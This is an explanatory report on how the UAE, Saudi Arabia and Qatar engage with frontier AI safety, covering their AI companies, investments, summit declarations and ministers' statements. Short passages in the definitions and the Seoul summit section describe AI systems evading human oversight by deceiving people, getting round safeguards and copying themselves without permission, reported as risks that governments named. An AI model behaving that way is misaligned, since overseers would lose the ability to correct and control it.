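# Gulf states and frontier AI safety: the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar on catastrophic risk

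## Who are the Gulf's AI actors, and what is frontier AI safety?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable artificial intelligence models from causing harm on a very large scale. Governments took it up together in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are relevant mainly because they own shares in American companies that build the leading models and are planning data centres at home, some of them large enough to train new models. None of the three has itself built a model that ranks with the best.

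### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it in 2026, so a promise about "frontier" models covers different systems each year.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems. Such harm could come from misuse, if a model helped someone with little training make a pathogen or helped attackers break into the software that runs a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intent and people cannot stop or correct them. Researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

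Much of what governments call "AI safety" concerns more ordinary harms, such as disinformation and biased decisions. Soliman (2023), in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, counted the dispute over whether to prioritize these short-term harms or existential threats among the obstacles to international agreement around the time of the Bletchley summit. This ambiguity is a recurring problem in interpreting Gulf statements, because an official who calls for safe AI may have either in mind.

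A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company promises to tighten its protections before release or hold the model back. The Emirati company G42 has published such a framework.

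Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Copying a frontier model costs far less than training one, and a thief can then strip out its safeguards. The physical and digital security of a data centre is therefore part of AI safety, wherever the data centre is.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, especially those made by the American company Nvidia. The industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The US government controls exports of the best chips. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to the Middle East AI News article *US approves up to 70,000 advanced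 AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

### The United Arab Emirates

Nearly all of the UAE's best-known AI bodies belong to Abu Dhabi, one of its seven emirates. Many are linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the federal president. He is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and the UAE's national security adviser, and according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026), he also oversees sovereign wealth and AI investment.

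Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops models. G42 began in 2018 under his Royal Group. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, took a stake in 2020, the American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 (Middle East AI News, *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*). By then G42 had said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had explained (quoted by the Associated Press in Fortune, 2024).

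G42's board mixes these interests. When Silver Lake announced its investment, the directors already included Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department, Jassem Al Zaabi. Both were still on the board at the end of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of a board meeting, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had joined them. G42 has American minority shareholders and a chairman who runs national security. The balance of ownership may shift again. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake.

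MGX is the investment arm of the same circle. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body that the president set up in January 2024, created the firm that March with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and MGX. By July 2026 MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026), and had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers. Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026) reports that it also joined a funding round for a third, Elon Musk's xAI. MGX, which is close to the Abu Dhabi government, therefore gains when frontier companies grow and could lose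 if safety rules slow them down.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council. The Government of Abu Dhabi established the council, and the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chairs its board. The council's own profile for the STS forum, an international science conference, includes the line "capability is sovereignty". When TII launched, the Abu Dhabi Media Office listed seven research fields, ranging from quantum research to directed energy, with no separate heading for AI. TII has since become best known for Falcon, a family of language models that Amazon also offers to its cloud customers. TII has published the weights of many Falcon models for anyone to download, which spreads the technology widely but means TII cannot recall a model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

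Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) trains researchers and builds models. Its governance involves the same people. MBZUAI (2025) announced that Sheikh Tahnoon, as chairman of the AI council, had reconstituted the university's board of trustees in February 2025, with Al Mubarak as chair and Peng Xiao among the members. Middle East AI News, in *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*, counted four of MGX's five directors among the appointees. Two outsiders also sit on the board: Daniela Rus, who directs the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD.

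The UAE's AI minister serves in the federal government, not Abu Dhabi's. The UAE created the post in 2017 and appointed Omar Al Olama to it. He speaks for the country on AI policy and represents it abroad, but he does not own the data centres or choose the investments.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 leads the consortium behind the campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) as the largest such deployment outside the United States. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a computing cluster whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

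Much less has been built so far. In July the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington wrote that the first 500 megawatts would come online during the year (Almheiri, 2026, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*). In December *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported two finished buildings, enough for 200 megawatts. The plan for a single site is also in doubt. Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in the spring of 2026, and *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that planners were redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

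### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a shorter chain of command, headed by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), created by royal decree in 2019, reports to the prime minister. It writes national policy on data and AI, runs data systems for the rest of the government and enforces the personal data law. SDAIA is the kingdom's nearest equivalent to an AI regulator, but it has also built the kind of product it would regulate. Its researchers trained the early versions of Allam, the Arabic language model that Humain now offers.

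The money comes from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion whose board the crown prince chairs. In May 2025 he launched Humain, a company owned by PIF, and became its chairman too, according to PIF's launch statement (2025). Semafor reported that PIF formed Humain by buying and merging existing AI businesses in the kingdom. Humain's business now includes data centres, the Allam language model, a chatbot and a line of computers (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). It also invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and its stake became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged.

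Humain may gain new owners, starting with another state entity, the national oil company Aramco. In October 2025, PIF and Aramco signed non-binding terms for Aramco to acquire a "significant minority stake" in Humain (PIF, 2025). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, which would bring in private shareholders. A listing would also require Humain to publish audited accounts, which outsiders cannot now count on.

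Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The 2030 target is about four times the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, which was 467 megawatts by the official count that Hancock cited. In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts to its arrangement with Nvidia, 50 of them for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Neither company named the customer, so it is unclear whose models will run there.

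### Qatar

Qatar has the thinnest record of the three. Its main actor is the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund, which Middle East AI News valued at $524 billion in *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*. QIA invested early in xAI, in a December 2024 funding round, a year before Qatar had a national AI company.

That company is Qai. *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, a statement from Qatar's Government Communications Office, describes it as a national AI company and a subsidiary of QIA, the state-owned fund. Qai's business is to develop, run and invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. Its chairman, Abdullah bin Hamad Al Misnad, has said that its mission is to make the transformation that AI brings happen responsibly, according to *Qatar Launches Qai, a National AI Company* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The remark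 is too general to show whether he had catastrophic risk in mind.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), which is older than the company Qai, does scientific research and built Fanar, an Arabic language model. It belongs to Hamad Bin Khalifa University, part of the Qatar Foundation, a state-backed organisation for education and research. The university has announced a partnership under which Qai will use the university's research for its infrastructure and systems.

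In December 2025, Qatar's Qai and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield agreed on a $20 billion joint venture, according to the Qatar Investment Authority's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure* (2025). This figure is not directly comparable with Emirati or Saudi capacity in gigawatts, because the venture will also invest outside Qatar and Brookfield will supply part of the capital.

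### Concern, or standing and chips?

Governments and companies in these states have signed warnings about frontier AI while spending heavily to get more of it. Their leaders may take catastrophic risk seriously, because a small, rich country that runs its ministries and hospitals on AI has much to lose from a cyberattack or a system that nobody can correct. Or they may support safety because doing so gets them into discussions with larger powers and reassures the US officials who decide on chip exports.

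Much of the evidence fits both. Soliman pointed out that the declaration governments signed at Bletchley has no specific policy goals, so signing it committed them to little, whatever their motive. After their meeting in 2025, G42's directors promised to "expand safety frameworks" for AI agents, in keeping with "national values, security requirements, and global best-practice governance", wording broad enough to cover both pandemics and export compliance. Almheiri, writing about her country's place in Pax Silica, the US-led group for securing AI supply chains, repeatedly stressed trust. Her example was a G42 system that gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over US chips in the UAE. She did not mention catastrophic risk, though a commercial attaché writing about trade would hardly be expected to.

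Stronger evidence of concern about safety would be costly steps that Washington had not asked for, such as holding back a profitable model after a bad test result, or funding research on loss of control without getting chips in return. Even these would not rule out a desire for international standing. A government, or even one person, can be both concerned about safety and self-interested. For example, a national security adviser who chairs an AI company has good reason both to fear an AI-assisted attack on his country and to want more Nvidia chips.

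## What have the Gulf states signed at the international AI summits?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The UAE joined the main declaration at all four, Saudi Arabia joined three and Qatar joined none. The declarations are not binding. Governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm, and ministers in Seoul wrote about biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. The Paris and New Delhi declarations contain neither warning, so the UAE did not express concern about catastrophic risk by joining them.

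| Main text | Parties | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Severe risk in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | No | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | "Severe risks": help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight |
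| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | None, but praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | No | None, only "potential security aspects" |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government focused the first summit on frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is close to what this field calls loss of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and wrote that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully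 understood the capabilities behind them.

This warning takes up one paragraph of a long document. Much of the rest covers the benefits of AI and ordinary harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The promises are also modest. Participants agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies at home, including tests for models and enough government expertise to use them. But they accepted that approaches would differ with "national circumstances" and set no deadlines.

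The official list of countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia but does not name their delegates. Qatar is missing, probably because Britain did not invite it to the summit. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that began at Bletchley, has an expert panel with nominees from the 30 countries Britain invited, according to the UK government's membership page for the report, and Qatar is not among the 30 countries listed there. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year late, but it is on the list of 30, so its case does not show that Qatar could have done the same.

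On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Gulf government or company. Singapore took part, so the group was not limited to large countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had endorsed the general warning but were not in the group that discussed who tests the models.

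### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration (UK government, 2024), again without a Gulf state. That day, 16 companies, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on testing for severe risks.

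The UAE and Saudi Arabia joined the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from a wider group of countries issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. It has the most detailed account of catastrophic risk of any summit declaration that Gulf governments have joined. Ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

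The Seoul statement drops the word "catastrophic", but it is stronger in substance than the Bletchley one because ministers described what a dangerous model would be able to do. They also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of home-grown models that could pose severe risks. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France.

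These clauses concerned the UAE's own developers as well as other countries' companies. On a strict reading, the Emirati government accepted a role in getting outsiders to test any model from G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute that might be dangerous. But the clause covers only frontier models that could pose severe risks, so a government that thinks its national models are too weak to qualify can conclude that it has nothing to do yet. Saudi Arabia could take the same view of Allam.

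Some countries seem to have signed the statement without sending anyone to the ministers' session. The Asia Business Daily counted 19 participants, including China and the EU. The statement was signed by 27 countries and the EU, but not by China, so by this count at least ten signatories were absent. The newspaper named 17 of the participants, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia attended.

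### Paris, February 2025

All three states took part in the Paris summit, but only the UAE signed. Saudi Arabia sent its foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, in place of the crown prince, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi data authority SDAIA, went with him and gave a speech about the kingdom's AI ethics and policies, which Arab News covered in *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology announced the country's participation in *Qatar Participates in the Third AI Action Summit in Paris*. Qatar's communications minister, Mohammad Al-Mannai, met his Kuwaiti counterpart at the summit to discuss digital cooperation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait and Qatar Discuss Strengthening Cooperation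 in AI and Digital Technology*.

Days before the summit, the UAE and France signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and President Emmanuel Macron watched their officials sign it when they met at the Élysée Palace. *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, describes the partnership between the countries as longstanding and strategic.

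France and India, the co-chairs, steered the summit towards other subjects. The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) is mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and help for developing countries. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but repeated none of the warnings. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The text does not mention the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by then. According to a footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the declaration covers only civilian uses of AI, in line with the approach of the earlier summits. A Gulf state's signature on these texts is therefore not evidence of its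 position on military AI.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for very different reasons according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

The UAE signed the declaration after the United States had rejected it, even though the UAE wanted American chips and so had strong reasons to please Washington. This suggests that its summit diplomacy did not simply follow the American line. But good relations with France are enough to explain the signature, and since the declaration contains nothing on severe risk, signing it is not evidence of the UAE's views on that subject.

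For the same reason, the missing Saudi and Qatari signatures do not show that either government had lost interest in catastrophic risk. The Saudi foreign ministry's notice about its delegation does not mention the declaration or give a reason for not signing it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, led the Emirati delegation to India on behalf of the president, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026).

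The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration when India announced it on 21 February. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Oman but not Qatar, although Qatar's state news agency covered the end of the summit (QNA, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Qatar's absence is harder to attribute to a short guest list than it was at Bletchley, because 90 countries are on this list. Qatar had joined the US-led Pax Silica group in January.

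The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to computing power. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments agreed that it was important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". They also recognised the importance of voluntary industry measures and of policies that "enable innovation". The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", or mention Bletchley or Seoul. It comes with several new voluntary projects, including the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. The governments only took note of most of these projects.

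Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. They could all accept it because it requires very little of any of them.

The United Kingdom also signed the New Delhi declaration, though it had rejected the Paris statement a year earlier as too vague and the New Delhi declaration contains even less about safety. Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models, and it helps run the International AI Safety Report, so a government can take severe risk seriously and still sign a declaration that omits it. The UAE and Saudi signatures in New Delhi are therefore not evidence of either concern or indifference.

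### How the wording changed

The change shows in how the texts treat loss of control, weapons and testing. The Bletchley text mentions "unintended issues of control", and the Seoul text lists specific behaviours, such as deception and self-copying. Bletchley also named biotechnology as an area of special concern, which the Seoul ministers narrowed to help with chemical and biological weapons. Neither subject appears in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Governments at Bletchley asked developers to evaluate their models, and ministers in Seoul wanted credible external evaluations. By New Delhi, this had been reduced to a voluntary pool of tools and benchmarks.

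One reason is that the hosts wanted different things. Britain had called a summit about safety. France wanted attention and money for its AI industry, and according to CSIS it announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. The number of parties also tripled between 2023 and 2026, and a larger group usually has to settle for a weaker text. Nothing in the declarations indicates that Gulf governments influenced the drafting, though they may have.

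The UAE's record is therefore hard to interpret. Concern about catastrophic risk could explain its signatures at Bletchley and Seoul, but so could a wish to be present at every large meeting about AI. Only the second motive explains its signatures in Paris and New Delhi, though the UAE may have had both. Saudi Arabia joined both of the texts that contain warnings but not the Paris text, which has none. That looks more like selective concern, but a single missing signature is weak evidence, particularly as the kingdom then joined the New Delhi text, which also has no warnings.

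Of the four declarations, the Seoul statement is the most useful for judging these governments because its content can be checked. Ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models and in promoting outside evaluations. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are better judged by whether they have done either at home than by their signatures.

### The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

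Gulf officials have also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by independent scientists, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries. In July 2025 the Saudi member was Fahad Albalawi, a senior AI adviser at SDAIA, and the Emirati member was Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the AI minister's office. Qatar had no member because the panel's membership is based on the invitation list for the Bletchley summit.

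Canada had nominated its chief science adviser, and Germany the head of its national AI research centre. Job titles are a rough guide to what someone contributes, but they suggest that the UAE did not treat this as a seat for a senior scientist, which is a little surprising because the country has its own AI university.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) devoted separate chapters of the report's second edition to cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Saudi and Emirati nominees were therefore reviewing detailed material on catastrophic risk at a time when the summit declarations no longer mentioned it. Their participation is a better sign of engagement than the Paris or New Delhi signature,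 although it required little of the governments, because the panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full control of the content, and no government had to agree with the result.

Saudi publicity overstated the role. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* presented SDAIA's participation for a second consecutive year as affirming the kingdom's "leading role" in responsible innovation. The title uses the word "drafting", but SDAIA's role was to comment on a text that other people write.

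Bengio and colleagues listed 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, including G42, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list also includes "HumAIn", probably the Saudi company Humain, though the entry gives no country.

The Gulf states have been less involved in the work on testing. Several countries have linked their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, in an international network. The network grew out of a statement by the leaders who met on the first day in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU as parties, and no Gulf state.

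The next day, in the statement that the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined, ministers planned to share good practice and, where appropriate, test data through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". They also wanted partnerships between safety institutes and these other institutions. The statement did not make the UAE or Saudi Arabia a member of the network, but under it a country without a safety institute could cooperate through a university or a data authority. Ministers also said that test methods should take account of different languages and cultures, and Gulf developers of Arabic models can contribute to that work.

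### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The signatories of the Paris statement, including the UAE, reaffirmed their commitment to start both.

One of the panel's 40 members, Tuka Alhanai, is from the UAE. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists nobody from Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Alhanai teaches computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, where she works on robust machine learning systems that support sensitive human decisions. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) called her one of two "representatives from the Arab region". The other is Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian computer scientist in Zürich.

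Calling Alhanai a "representative" is misleading. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. Her seat is a credit to her and to research in Abu Dhabi, but it does not commit the Emirati government to anything, and the opinions she gives on the panel are her own.

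The Global Dialogue is a better source for the UAE government's opinion. Omar Al Olama, the country's AI minister, spoke on the president's behalf at its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026), he asked other countries to shift their focus from regulation to the "governance of impact and outcomes". He also wanted them to concentrate less on individual AI models and more on building "integrated ecosystems" of governments, critical sectors and society.

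Al Olama's approach differs considerably from what the UAE signed in Seoul. The ministers there planned to assess individual models by finding out what each one can do, deciding at what point it becomes too dangerous, and having outsiders check. One can defend Al Olama's approach by arguing that harm depends on where and how people use a model, but it is poorly suited to the worst cases. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a government has to know before release, because the damage may be irreversible by the time it can measure outcomes. Al Olama may not have been thinking of such cases, since the Aletihad account of his speech does not mention severe risk.

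### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

The UAE will soon have more say over what governments discuss at the summits. Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the UAE will host the next in 2028. The UAE will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting at Bletchley.

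It is unclear how much influence the UAE will have in Geneva. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that he looked forward to working with the UAE. In August the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) set out the plans without mentioning the UAE. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme, and will hold preparatory events with governments, companies and researchers.

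The plans may still change. In February Parmelin had said that Geneva would focus on international law and on rules all countries could accept, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. That idea should appeal to the UAE, which is small but has more computing power than most small countries.

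Emirati statements about the two summits are broad. The announcement in the Emirati magazine Al Jundi (2026) included global standards for safe AI and the sharing of best practice in "managing technological risks". It also promised "flexible and balanced governance frameworks" and presented the hosting role as a sign of growing international confidence in the UAE. It did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control. Such announcements are mainly publicity, however, and the UAE has two years to decide on a programme.

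The earlier summits show what a host can do with that time. Britain chose the guests, made frontier risk the subject and started a scientific report that continued after the meeting. In Seoul, the co-chairs got companies to make written promises. France put AI's energy use on a summit agenda for the first time, and India focused its meeting on access and development. A host can decide what countries are asked to sign, but it cannot make them sign, and the United States and Britain did not sign France's declaration.

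The UAE could therefore invite Qatar and other countries that were not at Bletchley, propose joint tests of Arabic-language models, or ask companies to report on what they promised in Seoul. Asking for those reports would be awkward, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute would have to report too. As host, the UAE could also put thresholds for severe risk back on the agenda without needing anyone's permission. It was one of the governments that planned to propose them by early 2025, but neither later declaration mentions them.

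## How does the UAE government speak of AI risk, and what has it done at home?

Emirati officials often say that AI needs limits, but they seldom describe the catastrophic risks that ministers set out in Seoul. In autumn 2026 they rejected calls to slow AI development. The UAE regulates personal data and children's use of social media, but it appears to have no law requiring developers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and no AI safety institute.

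### Omar Al Olama's warnings

Most of the government's public statements on AI risk come from Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, whose job has grown since 2017. He took on the digital economy and remote work in 2020, and in 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office and of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office, according to the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. The prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, so Al Olama works closely with Dubai's leaders, but the largest AI companies and investments belong to Abu Dhabi.

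| Date | Occasion | Danger he named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Dubai Assembly for Generative AI | A "big catastrophe" if regulation takes too long |
| November 2023 | Fortune Global Forum, Abu Dhabi | Overregulation; also job losses and misinformation |
| October 2024 | Global Future Councils, Dubai | Governments losing control of AI |
| July 2026 | UN dialogue, Geneva | "Tyrannical" AI that serves only a few |
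| September 2026 | Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference | Attacks on data centres |
| 8 October 2026 | CNBC interview | Excessive pessimism; also misinformation and loss of control |
| 14 October 2026 | Remarks on autonomous arms | AI in weapons |
| 26 October 2026 | Dubai AI Festival | Disruption to the public and private sectors |

Disruption to work, misinformation and loss of control each come up twice in this list, so no single danger dominates. His most regular theme is that governments should not be too fearful or too strict, which he argued in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

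Al Olama made the argument most vividly at the Fortune forum, less than four weeks after the UAE joined the Bletchley Declaration. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he compared AI to the printing press, which rulers kept out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years. Calligraphers feared for their jobs, and others feared that printers would spread false texts. He said that people now have similar worries about AI, and that a ban can do lasting damage to a region.

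The comparison with the printing press works for ordinary harms, because a society can retrain calligraphers and correct bad books. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because an early press could not help a novice make a pathogen and could not act against its owner's instructions.

Seven weeks before the Fortune forum, Al Olama warned a generative AI conference at Dubai's Museum of the Future of a "big catastrophe" if regulation took too long (The National, 2023). The two speeches are compatible, since a minister can want rules that are both early and light, but his emphasis was very different when he addressed business leaders at the Fortune forum.

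His clearest early warning about loss of control came in October 2024, when he addressed the Global Future Councils, a network of experts run by the World Economic Forum. *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024) reports him saying that governments had to introduce boundaries for AI or risk losing control of it. He may have meant AI systems that people cannot stop, or the more common worry among ministers that a technology will spread faster than the state can regulate it.

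Six months later, he told more than 150 officials and experts at a retreat in Dubai that the UAE was focused on accelerating AI over the next decade and did not want to get caught up in the debate between regulation and innovation. Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* also reported that he wanted AI to be "frictionless" and expected start-ups in the UAE to build their business around it from the beginning. In an interview in Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* (2026), he described the next 50 years as decisive, arguing that either AI would strengthen the UAE's global position or the country would become one of many competing for a smaller share of the market. He describes the danger of falling behind more concretely than the danger of losing control of AI.

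At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the UAE's AI minister asked governments to shift their attention from regulation to outcomes. He also warned that AI could become tyrannical unless "the many" had access to it (The National, 2026). He wanted computing infrastructure spread around the world and an independent judiciary to help institutions such as the UN shape the technology. MITSMR Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* interpreted this as a warning about the concentration of economic and technological power in a few companies or countries.

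That is a serious concern, and it suits the UAE, which depends on chips that American companies design. It is harder to reconcile with the situation at home, where one man, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs G42, MGX and Abu Dhabi's AI council. Al Olama asked delegates to look at the future through an optimistic lens, days after the UN's scientific panel had warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it.

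Al Olama's remarks in September 2026 were about a danger the UAE had already experienced. Salesforce, an American software company, lost both of its Emirati data centres on the first day of the war with Iran. Stan (2026), in *UAE minister*, reported that Al Olama called data centres "more important than bridges" and announced that the UAE would stop advertising their locations. This was a practical security measure in response to war, not to what AI models might do, though better protection for data centres can also protect model weights.

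### Weapons

In October 2026 Al Olama called on the major powers to agree on regulating AI in destructive systems. *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) presented this as a call for a united global strategy on weapons. Autonomous arms can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Here he did ask for international limits, but on one use of AI rather than on the most capable models. A drone that picks its own targets may run on a small, cheap model. An agreement on such weapons could save many lives, but it would not address the risk of a frontier model helping someone make a pathogen. The main burden would also fall on the major powers, so the UAE gave up little by asking.

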